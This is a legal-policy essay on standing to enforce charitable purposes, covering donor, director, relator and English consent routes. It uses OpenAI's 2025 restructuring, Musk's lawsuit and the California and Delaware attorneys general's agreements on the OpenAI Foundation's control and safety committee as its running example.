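One lawsuit can be brought both on an organisation's behalf and to protect its purpose, as the trustees' suit for the college was in *Holt*. Musk's suit also did both, until he lost the claims he had made on OpenAI's behalf.

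### Enforcing the terms of a gift

The leading case against letting donors sue is the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). The Herzog Foundation gave the university $250,000 in matching grants in 1987 and 1988 for scholarships in medical subjects for students in need. The university spent the grants on nursing students and closed its nursing school in 1991. The foundation alleged that the money had then gone into general funds. It sought an accounting and an order that the university either restore the scholarship fund or send the money to another charity that would run it.

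The foundation relied on a state law that lets a charity drop a restriction with the donor's written consent. A lower appeal court had thought it strange to require a donor's consent and then deny the donor a hearing when the charity failed to ask for it. The Connecticut Supreme Court disagreed and held that the foundation could not sue. Under the older judge-made law, a donor could not sue unless it had expressly reserved some right over the gift. The drafters of the model for the Connecticut statute had meant to make it easier for charities to escape outdated restrictions, and lawsuits by donors would have defeated that aim. They also worried that donors who kept control over their gifts would lose their tax deductions. The case ended there, so no judge decided whether the university had misspent the money.

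Under *Herzog*, a well-advised donor can still write a right of enforcement into the gift. The L.B. Research and Education Foundation did something close to this in 2000, when it gave $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). If UCLA broke the terms, the money was to go to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco. In 2003 the foundation sued, alleging among other things that UCLA had appointed an unqualified person over the objections of the foundation and the attorney general.

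In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, Justice Vogel (2005) held that the gift agreement was a conditional contract that the donor could enforce. She added that the donor could have sued even if the gift had created a charitable trust. The court ruled on the pleadings, before hearing evidence, and said that evidence might change its reading of the agreement. *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on California law, nevertheless describes the case as the apparent start of a move towards donor standing.

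Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that states may adopt, provides that the settlor of a charitable trust "may maintain a proceeding to enforce the trust", even if the settlor did not reserve that right. The section covers only trusts, so a person who gave money to a charitable corporation would first have to show that the gift created a trust. Legal scholars also disagree about whether a settlor may transfer the right to someone else, which matters for any purpose that takes longer than a lifetime to achieve.

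McLaughlin (2025), in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century*, finds that the general trend has favoured donors, but haphazardly. The same gift can now fall under different rules for arbitrary reasons, and she recommends a single uniform act.

The main objection is that donors would control charities long after conditions had changed. Goodwin warns that permanent restrictions can amount to "an effective privatization of a charity's mission". An attorney general can quietly let an obsolete restriction lapse, and she thinks *Smithers* threatens that freedom. The UCLA gift illustrates her concern. Its terms required a tenured full professor who was a trained cardiac surgeon and did basic research. A university lawyer told the Los Angeles Business Journal that a colleague had worried about how detailed the requirements were. UCLA accepted the money because it believed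 it already had a suitable candidate, but several years later it still could not fill the post. An AI laboratory that had promised an early donor to publish all its research could be in a worse position if its staff came to think publication was dangerous.

Supporters of donor suits usually reply that the charity agreed to the terms and took the money. If the original purpose has become impossible or impracticable, the charity can ask a judge to approve a similar one under the doctrine of *cy pres*. A donor's suit brings the disagreement into the open, whereas an attorney general who quietly tolerates a breach lets the charity release itself from the terms. Legislatures could also limit the right to sue to donors who made large gifts with explicit written terms, and exclude their heirs, though this would have barred Mrs Smithers's suit and could block other important ones.

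Both camps in this debate have some stake in its outcome. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Intent*, an advocacy group's survey of state laws, quotes the historian Martin Morse Wooster's view that the dispute is "largely ideological", with donors tending to the right and foundation executives to the left.

On balance, donors have a good case for being able to enforce a charity's written promises to them. But such promises do little to protect OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's donors gave $130.5 million, while Etzioni puts the Foundation's stake in the company at roughly $130 billion. A donor could try to argue that the whole stake grew from the original gifts, but a claim about how the charity spent a particular gift would not ordinarily reach assets a thousand times as large.

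### Enforcing the charity's whole purpose

A claim about the whole purpose would reach those assets, but deciding who may bring it is difficult. Atkinson (1998), in *Unsettled Standing*, examined who else should enforce the duties of the people who run charities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rethinking Who Can Sue a Charity* describes an ordinary citizen, Mr Garland, who tried to challenge a merger that the attorney general had reviewed and allowed. He complained, "We've been shut off before a case can be made."

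An economic argument supports giving a charity's donors the right to sue. People give to a nonprofit partly because it promises not to distribute its surplus to the people who control it. They usually cannot check what it does with the money, so they rely on that promise much as a customer relies on a contract. On this view, treating the gift as finished once the money is paid ignores the reason the donor gave it. The argument also covers customers who pay a nonprofit for a service, because they rely on the same promise. It does not cover people who receive free help, because they would accept the same help from an ordinary company and so do not rely on the promise. The argument would therefore favour OpenAI's early donors over humanity in general, although the mission is meant to benefit humanity.

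Courts have been unwilling to go this far. In *Herbst v. University of Colorado Foundation* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 2022), two graduates, a student and a donor who had also been a trustee sued the university's fundraising charity. According to *Colorado Court Reaffirms UPMIFA's Standing Requirements*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, they argued that the charity had lost more than $1 billion in potential returns by paying managers to pick investments instead of buying index funds. The court held that none of them had the special interest needed to sue. A contrary ruling would have let any donor, graduate or student ask a judge to review the investment policy.

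Supporters of looser rules argue that states that have tried them did not see the increase in suits of this kind that opponents predict. In 1945 Wisconsin let any ten donors or potential beneficiaries sue to enforce a charitable trust if the attorney general refused to act. There appear to be no reported cases of donors or beneficiaries using the law before the state replaced it in 1969. New Jersey's courts began allowing beneficiaries to sue in the late 1960s, and there seem to have been no reported private suits there in the following decade either. McLaughlin likewise finds no flood of vexatious suits in the states that now allow donors to sue.

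This evidence is reassuring for most charities, but it also suggests that few people would use the right to sue. A plaintiff who wins for the public gets little personally and may have to pay the lawyers. Opponents add that nobody has good data on how much wrongdoing at charities goes undetected, so the benefit of extra enforcement is uncertain.

The record is a poor guide to an organisation like OpenAI, which has rich competitors and determined critics. Courts can require a plaintiff with a doubtful case to post security for the charity's costs, and can refuse any settlement that pays the plaintiff more than the expense of suing. These rules discourage people who sue for money, but they do much less to discourage a rival, who may profit from the delay a lawsuit causes even if the case fails.

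### Suing on the charity's behalf

Directors are a much smaller group, and they have accepted a legal duty to the charity. Traynor relied on both points in *Holt* when he rejected the argument that only the attorney general could protect charities from harassing litigation. Directors can still be mistaken or quarrelsome.

Turner's fellow directors raised the objection about cost. Once she had left the board, they argued, she no longer owed the charity any duty and could go on draining its resources. Guerrero gave several answers:

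- Very few people are former directors with a lawsuit still running.
- They owed a duty to the charity when they filed, and a sound claim does not become a bad one when its author loses a seat.
- Any recovery goes to the charity, and plaintiffs cannot obtain legal fees unless they win.

The defendants also proposed a compromise in which an ousted director could continue the lawsuit only by showing that the board had acted in bad faith to stop it. Guerrero refused, because a plaintiff can rarely prove colleagues' motives and trying would often require a separate hearing. Courts in New York and Arizona had already let ousted directors continue their lawsuits. The court was less worried about losing a plaintiff in ordinary companies, because another shareholder can usually take over the case, while a charity may have nobody else who can.

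The objection is still serious, since Turner needed more than six years to establish that she could continue her suit. But much of the expense came from uncertainty over who could sue, so a clear rule in favour of directors might have saved the charity money.

Of the three claims to sue, the directors' is the strongest. Directors know the facts, they are few, and they cannot keep the proceeds. But at least one director must disagree with the board. The osteopathic college had three dissenters among its 26 trustees, but a board that chooses its own successors can easily end up with none, leaving no director to bring the claim. Some charities have members who can sue instead, but at Turner's foundation the directors were the only members.

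One proposal would fill this gap with independent monitoring firms, which would inspect a charity's conduct and sue if it broke its charter. Supporters of the proposal expect competition to discipline the firms, since one that filed foolish suits or missed obvious abuses would lose clients. But the effect of competition depends on who the clients are. A firm paid by the board has a reason to go easy on it, and one paid by donors will tend to pursue what those donors want.

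## Private suits under public supervision

Private suits under public supervision are a middle position between leaving enforcement to officials and letting insiders and donors sue as they see fit. Private parties bring the cases and usually pay for them, but an official or a judge decides which go ahead, or at least has a say in them. The aim is to use what insiders know while keeping out rivals and people with grudges.

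Four versions of private suits under public supervision are in use, and they would treat the same complaint differently. Suppose three safety researchers leave OpenAI. They say the OpenAI Foundation has given its Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt a release, too few staff to use those powers effectively, because its two employees cannot check a new model properly before its release. The researchers want a court to order the Foundation to hire more staff, and they seek no money for themselves. None of them has ever been a director, officer or donor.

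Even if they can prove these facts and California law applies to the Foundation, although it is a Delaware corporation, they might lose, because judges rarely overrule a board's decisions about staffing. A court might also refuse to hear them at all.

### Relator status in California

A relator sues in the name of the people of California, so anyone may apply, whether or not they have a connection to the charity. Guerrero set out the procedure in *Turner v. Victoria*, and the California Attorney General (2022) described it in the brief he filed in support of Turner:

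1. The applicant sends the attorney general a sworn complaint, a sworn statement of the facts and a legal argument for suing in the people's name. The proposed defendant receives the application too.
2. The proposed defendant has 15 days to argue against it, and the applicant may reply.
3. The attorney general decides whether the case should go ahead.
4. A successful applicant gives a $500 undertaking to cover costs or damages that the court may award to the defendant, and finds guarantors for all the expenses of the case.

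The attorney general keeps control after that. He can rewrite the complaint, and the relator cannot change it without his approval. The relator must promptly send him every paper filed in the case. He can take over the case or drop it at any stage.

Relators therefore pay for lawsuits they do not control. Guerrero noted that even a relator who wins may be unable to recover lawyers' fees, and she doubted that many people would volunteer. She also observed that section 5223 does not appear to let relators ask a court to remove a director.

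Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for relator status in connection with their federal lawsuit. OpenAI told the judge in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) that the attorney general had denied the application on April 14, 2025. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the refusal letter, in which Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that Musk appeared to want the charity's assets for his own use, whereas "as a general rule, a relator has no personal stake in the relief sought".

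Noble's rule is nearly the opposite of the ordinary rule on standing, which requires plaintiffs to have a stake of their own. Musk failed as a relator because he wanted too much for himself, but he continued his lawsuit as a donor.

Musk's lawyers told the federal judge that the refusal was not final and they might challenge it in state court, according to MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025). In June, Noble replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that she was answering only as a courtesy, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

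The three researchers would not have Musk's problem, since they want nothing for themselves. But the attorney general could refuse them for many other reasons. He might think two staff members are enough, or prefer to raise the matter with the Foundation privately. If he agreed, they would have to pay for a case against one of the richest charities in the world. Even then, he could end it as late as the week before trial.

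### Special-interest standing

Under special-interest standing, a judge decides whether a plaintiff's connection to the charity is close enough to sue. The plaintiff files an ordinary lawsuit, and the judge rules on the connection when the charity asks for the case to be dismissed. Plaintiffs who pass this test run and pay for their own cases.

In *Kania v. Chatham* (1979), a North Carolina court explained that the beneficiaries of a charitable trust are necessarily indefinite, so there are "few situations" in which anyone has enough interest to sue.

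In *Hooker v. Edes Home*, a District of Columbia court let Mary Hooker sue over a fundamental change to a home that Margaret Edes had provided for in a 1905 will. Hooker belonged to a limited class of people whom the home might take in, and the change could affect all of them. She could sue even though the trustees had discretion to turn her away.

In 1993, Mary Grace Blasko, Curt Crossley and David Lloyd tried to identify what persuades judges in these cases. They were law students at New York University, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The rules on who can sue are constantly evolving*, and some state courts have since adopted their five factors as a test:

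- how extraordinary the challenged act and the requested remedy are
- whether the charity or its directors have committed fraud or other misconduct
- whether the attorney general is available and effective
- who benefits from the charity, and how closely they are connected to it
- any other circumstances particular to the case

The factors have no fixed weights, so plaintiffs cannot be sure they have standing until they have paid for a lawsuit and a hearing. But a judge can consider an attorney general's failure to act, while an applicant for relator status can raise that failure only with the attorney general.

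The researchers would probably lose at this stage. How many people a committee employs is an everyday management decision, and they have not accused anyone of fraud. Two attorneys general already supervise OpenAI, so a judge would be reluctant to find that public enforcement is unavailable. The mission is meant to benefit all of humanity, and the researchers do not belong to a smaller class of beneficiaries like Hooker's. Their expertise and lack of a financial motive would count in their favour, but only under the last factor.

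They would have a stronger case if the Foundation had abolished the committee altogether, which would make the act more extraordinary, or had falsely told officials that it employed 20 people, which would introduce misconduct. They would still have trouble showing that they had more at stake than anyone else.

A further obstacle in California is that the Court of Appeal read the doctrine narrowly in the Narcotics Anonymous case (*Ruling on Appeal*, 2022). A judge might be reluctant to extend the doctrine to a charitable corporation, because the legislature has already listed who can sue one.

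### Consent in England and Wales

Section 115 of the Charities Act 2011 requires most private plaintiffs in England and Wales to get permission from the Charity Commission, the government regulator, before suing over how a charity is run. Those who may apply are the charity itself, any trustee, "any person interested in the charity" and, if the charity is local, any two residents of the area it serves. Cases brought by the attorney general, with or without a relator, are exempt.

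According to *Enforcing charitable trusts* (Jing, 2021), Parliament has never clearly defined "any person interested", although the rule dates from 1853. One judge compared the search for a definition to chasing "a will-o'-the-wisp". In practice, courts look for an interest in the charity's proper administration that is different from, or clearly greater than, that of an ordinary member of the public.

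The Commission must then consider whether it could deal with the matter itself. If so, it must refuse permission unless there are special reasons to grant it. *Charity Proceedings*, a guide by the law firm Nelsons, quotes the Commission as saying that it generally authorises only cases that are "contentious, intractable, and difficult" and cannot be resolved in another way.

If the Commission refuses permission, the applicant can ask a High Court judge for it. The judge makes a fresh decision but gives weight to the Commission's view. The claim must have a real prospect of success, and the applicant must be acting in good faith. Litigation must also be "the least unsatisfactory course" for the charity as a whole. Applicants who obtain permission run their own case and normally pay for it, though some of the cost can fall on the charity.

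Green (2024) applied this test in *Avtar Singh Atwal & Anor v The Charity Commission* to a dispute over a Sikh temple near Wolverhampton. Twenty-two members of its congregation wanted to remove the trustees. They alleged that the trustees had failed for years to register the temple as a charity, had produced no proper accounts and had let people connected with them benefit privately. The trustees disputed most of this, though apparently not the failure to register.

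The Commission had contacted the temple in March 2023, after a complaint. That June it closed its case because the trustees had promised to register, but they did not. In November the members asked for permission to sue. The Commission refused in February 2024, mainly because it wanted the two sides to try mediation first. The trustees agreed to a mediation in April and cancelled it a few days beforehand. In July, several of them applied to register a new charity with the same name as the temple, under a constitution that put the trustees in control.

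By then the members had applied to the High Court for permission to sue. The Commission told them that it could not act unless they withdrew the application or lost. Its lawyer explained that it did not want to investigate matters that a court might also decide.

Green believed the Commission could solve the problem faster and more cheaply than a court, but he did not believe it would "really act unless its feet are held to the fire". In October 2024 he gave the members permission to sue, then paused the case so the Commission could act and the two sides could try mediation again. The order also protected the members from running out of time to sue, a risk for applicants waiting for a decision.

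If the OpenAI Foundation were an English charity, the three researchers would first have to show that, as former employees of a company it controls, they are "interested" in it. They might succeed, since they are concerned with its proper administration and know more about the matter than the public does. The Charity Commission would then almost certainly refuse permission to sue, because it can itself investigate a charity, demand documents and give directions to trustees.

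If the Commission opened an inquiry into the committee's staffing, a judge would probably let it finish. If the Commission did nothing for a year, the researchers could go to the High Court and rely on Green's decision.

### Suing first and notifying the attorney general

Private plaintiffs can also sue without permission if they notify the attorney general, who may then take part. California's section 5142 allows this for the insiders and interested donors it lists. The Legislature decided in advance who could be trusted to sue, so neither an official nor a judge has to examine each plaintiff's motives.

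The plaintiff controls the case and pays for it. An attorney general who joins can present evidence and oppose a remedy or a settlement, but he cannot simply drop the case, as he could with a relator's case. If directors have profited from dealings with their own charity, the plaintiff must make the attorney general a party. In the *Turner* brief, the California Attorney General contrasted directors' lawsuits with relator cases, which take up a great deal of his office's time.

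Notifying the attorney general takes little effort, but plaintiffs who forget to do it give defendants an argument. In *Summers v. Colette* (California, 2019), a director sued over self-dealing at a charity called the Waystation and later lost her seat on the board. The defendants argued that she had neither notified the attorney general nor made him a party to the suit.

The three researchers could not sue under section 5142, however strong their evidence, because its list of eligible plaintiffs does not include current or former employees. Their best option would be to take the evidence to a sitting director of the Foundation, who could file the same claim without anyone's permission. But the directors decided how many staff the committee should have, so they may not want to sue over it.

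A legislature could add former employees to the list. The researchers' claim would then go ahead, and the attorney general could tell the judge that the committee had enough staff or that he was already dealing with the problem. This would be the researchers' easiest route to a hearing, but it would also be open to every former employee with a grievance against any charity in the state, including charities that could not afford to defend themselves.

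### When the gatekeeper is the problem

The main objection to public supervision is that it may let the official whose inaction prompted a lawsuit decide whether the lawsuit can proceed. If the researchers had first complained to California's attorney general and heard nothing, they would need the same office's permission to become relators and show that it had missed something. An office that had negotiated with OpenAI over the committee would have an extra reason to refuse, because the case would suggest that its supervision had failed.

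Even without bad faith, an office with too few lawyers to bring a case may also have too few to supervise a relator. Relator status is therefore least useful when the office is overworked, and overwork is one of the main reasons for allowing private suits.

California's courts have taken the objection seriously. The three trustees in *Holt* sued without the attorney general's permission, so their case could not have gone ahead if they had needed it. In *Turner*, the Court of Appeal suggested that ousted directors could apply to become relators. It accepted that "political concerns" may discourage an attorney general from investigating respectable trustees, but thought the procedure still gave charities adequate protection. Guerrero disagreed. She thought the procedure would add to the attorney general's workload, and she saw some value in letting directors sue even when the attorney general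 believes they are wrong.

Defenders can reply that a refusal is often correct. Noble's suspicion of Musk looks reasonable in hindsight. By OpenAI's account, nine months after her letter he demanded that the charity pay him, though he later dropped the demand. Letting someone make that demand in the name of the people of California would be hard to justify. But her office was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring when it turned him down, and a less obviously self-interested applicant might have wondered whether the review affected the decision.

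A better reply is to let the applicant appeal to someone else, as English law does. The judge in *Atwal* had to decide only whether the Commission was likely to use its powers, which is the question that matters most to people whose complaint an official has ignored. He did not have to find that the Commission had broken the law. But the members got that far only because they were willing to fund the case themselves, and they waited eleven months after first asking the Commission, which is long enough for an AI company to release several models.

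American judges might be able to do something similar without new legislation. In March 2025 Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, discussed Musk's case in *Emergency pod*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. She suggested that the judge could appoint a "special interest party" to protect the public's interest if the judge thought an attorney general was failing to act for political reasons. Both attorneys general reached agreements with OpenAI that October, so the situation she described did not arise.

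Her suggestion would not help the three researchers much. A judge can bring another party into a case only if someone has already filed one, and the researchers cannot file one. Judges may also struggle to tell why an official has not acted, since attorneys general often keep investigations confidential. A judge could ask the official for this information, which Delaware's attorney general volunteered in Musk's case, and could treat a refusal to answer as a sign that nothing was happening.

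A legislature could go further and set a deadline. The researchers would send their evidence to the attorney general, who would have perhaps 60 days to act on it, let them sue, or refuse with written reasons. If the attorney general refused or did not answer, they could ask a judge for permission to sue. The judge would consider the strength of the claim and whether the attorney general was likely to act on it.

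An attorney general could try to defeat this arrangement by opening an inquiry and then neglecting it. A court might prevent that by following Green's order, which paused the members' lawsuit instead of dismissing it and allowed either side to return to court at any time.

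## What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI in 2025

Officials can also enforce a charity's purpose without a lawsuit. Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California did this with OpenAI. They investigated its restructuring plan, negotiated changes, and in October 2025 agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for about 20 commitments.

### A year of negotiation

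In autumn 2024 the press reported that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Its investors could ask for their money back if it did not do so within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*. In October Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings wrote to OpenAI's lawyers that her office needed to review any such deal before it closed. She said OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in ensuring that charitable assets did not pass to private interests "without due consideration". Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, replied that the charity would receive "full value" for its stake.

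On December 27, OpenAI (2024) published its plan to end the charity's control of the business. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the charity would hold shares in the PBC and hire staff for projects in health care, education and science. The two attorneys general would also have lost authority over most of OpenAI, because their authority over the business depended on the charity's control of it.

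Opponents made two demands in April 2025. In *An Open Letter*, the Not for Private Gain coalition asked the attorneys general to keep the charity in control. Using the test from *Oberly*, it argued that giving up control over how artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed would threaten the charity's purpose. The San Francisco Foundation published a petition that went further, asking Bonta to move the charity's assets to charities independent of OpenAI. Supporters pointed to Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit that transferred assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Blue Cross gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

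On May 5 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. A week later Not for Private Gain objected that the new plan still lacked an enforceable duty to put the mission first. Under the old structure, the mission ranked above commercial interests and the attorneys general could enforce that ranking, whereas the directors of an ordinary PBC only have to balance the two.

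OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition on May 15. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they made four main arguments to Bonta:

- The petition attacked a plan that OpenAI had dropped. The charity would not convert or sell anything, and could remove the PBC's directors whenever it liked.
- The charity's assets now consisted mainly of its stake in the business. It had received that stake in 2019 in exchange for other assets, at a price based on an independent valuation, and nobody had diverted it.
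- The health-care cases of the 1990s rested on statutes that did not apply to OpenAI.
- Many investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure, and others had made their money conditional on changing it. Without that money, rivals with no charitable purpose would build AGI first.

The argument about assets reasonably answers the petition if the 2019 valuation was sound, but it does not answer Not for Private Gain, which objected to the loss of a duty. OpenAI's lawyers largely confirmed this problem when they told Bonta that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects. The lawyers also declined to discuss whether California had authority over a Delaware charity, saying there was no point while both sides were cooperating.

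The two attorneys general also raised safety on September 5, after reports linking ChatGPT to several deaths. In a joint letter quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, they called the deaths "unacceptable" and said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reports that they sent the letter to OpenAI's board while still reviewing the restructuring. A group of 44 attorneys general had warned OpenAI and other companies about children's safety a week earlier. Jennings and Bonta could also say that harming ChatGPT users breached a charity's purpose, and their review gave them leverage over OpenAI.

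OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction on October 10 and 13. It signed an agreement with Bonta's office on October 27, and Jennings issued her decision the next day.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 numbered paragraphs. Its most important terms concern who controls OpenAI Group, the new PBC.

The OpenAI Foundation holds Class N shares in OpenAI Group, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, agree to a sale of the company or its material assets, or let holders of other shares vote on the appointment of directors. The Foundation has these powers only while it keeps its Class N shares, and the memorandum leaves the decision to keep them to the Foundation's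 board.

The word "sole" applies to appointing directors, not to removing them. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be hard to do against the Foundation's wishes. It owns about 26 percent of the common shares, so roughly nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote in favour. But the Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and for technical work on society's resilience to AI. If it sold shares to raise that sum at the October 2025 valuation, its holding would fall to about 21 percent, and about 84 percent of the other shares would be enough.

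OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". This partly meets the objection that Not for Private Gain had raised in May, but the rule covers only those issues, and the memorandum does not define them. Suppose OpenAI could increase revenue by making a chatbot harder to stop talking to. The directors would have to ignore the revenue if they treated this as a safety issue, but could consider it if they treated it as product design.

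The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the company's directors. The first chair was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

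The Foundation and OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, "consistent with current practice". The committee's existing authority came from a September 2024 board resolution, which Not for Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to publish. Outsiders therefore know that the committee can stop a release, but not which other decisions need its approval. When the agreements took effect, the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff.

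The committee can get help, however, because OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its employees, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee lacked staff, it would have little reason to blame the company unless the Foundation had asked for more.

Other terms are meant to separate the two boards and keep the public informed. Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both must take annual training in the duties they owe to each, taught partly by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

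The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The 21 days begin only when the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general may hire experts to review the change, and the Foundation must repay the reasonable cost. He cannot veto the change, but if he objected, he would have those 21 days to persuade OpenAI to reconsider or ask a judge for an injunction. The Foundation's promise to pay covers only these reviews, so it would not fund an outside expert to examine the safety of a new model.

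Six of the memorandum's nine introductory clauses concern OpenAI's ties to California, including jobs, office space and tax revenue. In another, the parties state that California's charity-supervision statute applies to the Foundation. OpenAI had avoided that question in May, so its signature strengthened the legal position of Bonta's office.

Most of Delaware's conditions match California's. Jennings's Statement of No Objection is a conditional decision by her office, whereas Bonta's memorandum is a signed agreement. The Delaware statement mainly adds a second enforcer with clearer authority over the Foundation's directors, because even the California memorandum defines their duties by Delaware law.

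Jennings's office also put particular weight on the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that OpenAI Group must use in carrying out its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not for Private Gain welcomed the Charter requirement, but noted that the promise is not in OpenAI Group's certificate and so does not legally bind the company.

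### Who can enforce the agreements

The table lists who could act on each main commitment and how they might learn of a breach.

| Commitment | Who could enforce it | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Control through Class N shares | Either attorney general; the Foundation, as shareholder | Advance notice, or a change to OpenAI Group's public certificate |
| Safety decisions on the mission alone | Either attorney general; a large enough group of OpenAI Group's shareholders | Board records, meetings with officials or a whistleblower |
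| Committee's power to halt releases | Either attorney general; the Foundation, under its contract with OpenAI Group | Notice of any material change to the power; failure to use it might emerge only after an accident |
| Second Foundation-only director | Either attorney general | Anyone can compare the two boards |
| Annual public report | Either attorney general | Anyone can see whether it has appeared |
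| Regular meetings | Either attorney general | The official's own office would know |
| 21 days' notice | Either attorney general | A later public filing or news report |
| Payment of review costs | Either attorney general | An unpaid invoice |

The memorandum sets no fine or other penalty for breaking any of these commitments. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose authority OpenAI accepted in advance. The attorney general could ask a judge there to order OpenAI to comply. He also reserved all his rights, so he could still bring an ordinary charity case against the Foundation's directors.

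The commitments that matter most are the hardest to enforce. A judge could easily order OpenAI to publish a missing report. It would be much harder to deal with a Safety and Security Committee that met regularly, asked few questions and approved every model. The attorney general would probably have to prove that its members had breached their duties, and *Oberly* gives boards wide latitude.

Only the attorney general and the Foundation are parties to the memorandum, but several of the promises, including the annual report, concern what OpenAI Group will do. If the company failed to publish the report, the attorney general would presumably have to pursue the Foundation for not making it comply. A lawyer at OpenAI OpCo, part of the for-profit business, signed on the Foundation's behalf.

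Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given his office accurate information and left out nothing material. If it had misled him, he could withdraw his agreement. But that would not necessarily undo the restructuring. Within six months, OpenAI was arguing in Musk's case that it was already too late to do so.

The Foundation and a future attorney general could also end the memorandum by written consent, without asking a judge or telling the public. If Bonta had obtained a court judgment with the same terms, a judge could have punished breaches as contempt and would have had to approve any change. Delaware's conditions offer some protection, because California's attorney general cannot waive them.

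Nobody outside the agreements has an express right to enforce them. California's memorandum applies "only to the Parties", so a donor, employee or ChatGPT user who saw a breach could report it but would have little basis to sue. OpenAI Group's shareholders have a little more power, because the rule on safety decisions is also in the company's certificate. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the restructuring with Not for Private Gain, thought the rule would make it easier for shareholders to win a suit accusing the directors of neglecting safety (80,000 Hours' podcast episode *OpenAI*, recorded in November 2025).

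Delaware law allows such a suit only from shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company, a stake worth about $10 billion in October 2025. If OpenAI's shares are listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock will be enough. Even then, the shareholders most likely to sue are those who have lost money from a safety failure, and shareholders would have little reason to object to a risk while it was still profitable.

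The memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other litigation, and Musk's suit continued. Bonta and Jennings could not promise OpenAI an end to private claims, but it still made substantial concessions, which is some evidence against the argument that officials need exclusive power to bargain well. OpenAI might have conceded more in return for such a promise.

### The price of the Foundation's stake

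OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI Group's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

Before the restructuring, the charity reportedly owned about 2 percent of the business, plus a right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. That right would have been worth an enormous amount if OpenAI came to dominate the world economy, but nothing if it became a large and successful company without doing so. The charity's new stake is worth far more than its old holdings if OpenAI is only large and successful, and probably less if it becomes dominant.

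*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the deal, uses the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, most of that would have gone to the charity and less than 1 percent to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor. Under the new structure, the Foundation would get roughly a quarter, before any dilution, plus whatever the warrant adds. The calculation is highly speculative, but OpenAI itself had defended the caps by saying that success might create far more wealth than any existing company.

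In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that hundreds of billions of dollars in value were transferred from the charity to investors. According to Obsolete, he thinks the charity should have received 20 to 40 percent of the business for its control alone. His argument about control seems overstated, because the Foundation kept some of its control, but his argument about the lost profits is stronger.

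Jennings had Moelis's analysis of the deal, and Whitmer says Jennings made her decision conditional on the deal being financially fair to the charity. Bonta's memorandum also relies on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view". It does not explain how anyone reached that view, how likely they thought extreme success was, or how they valued the warrant. The advisers may well have done careful work, but the public cannot check it. Not for Private Gain said it would be pleased if the stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of what the charity gave up, but that it could not tell whether they did.

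The coalition also worried about the warrant's effect on safety. The Foundation receives the extra shares only if OpenAI Group grows quickly enough. This gives the Foundation a financial reason to hurry, even though its Safety and Security Committee decides whether to delay the company's products.

### Whether it was a good bargain

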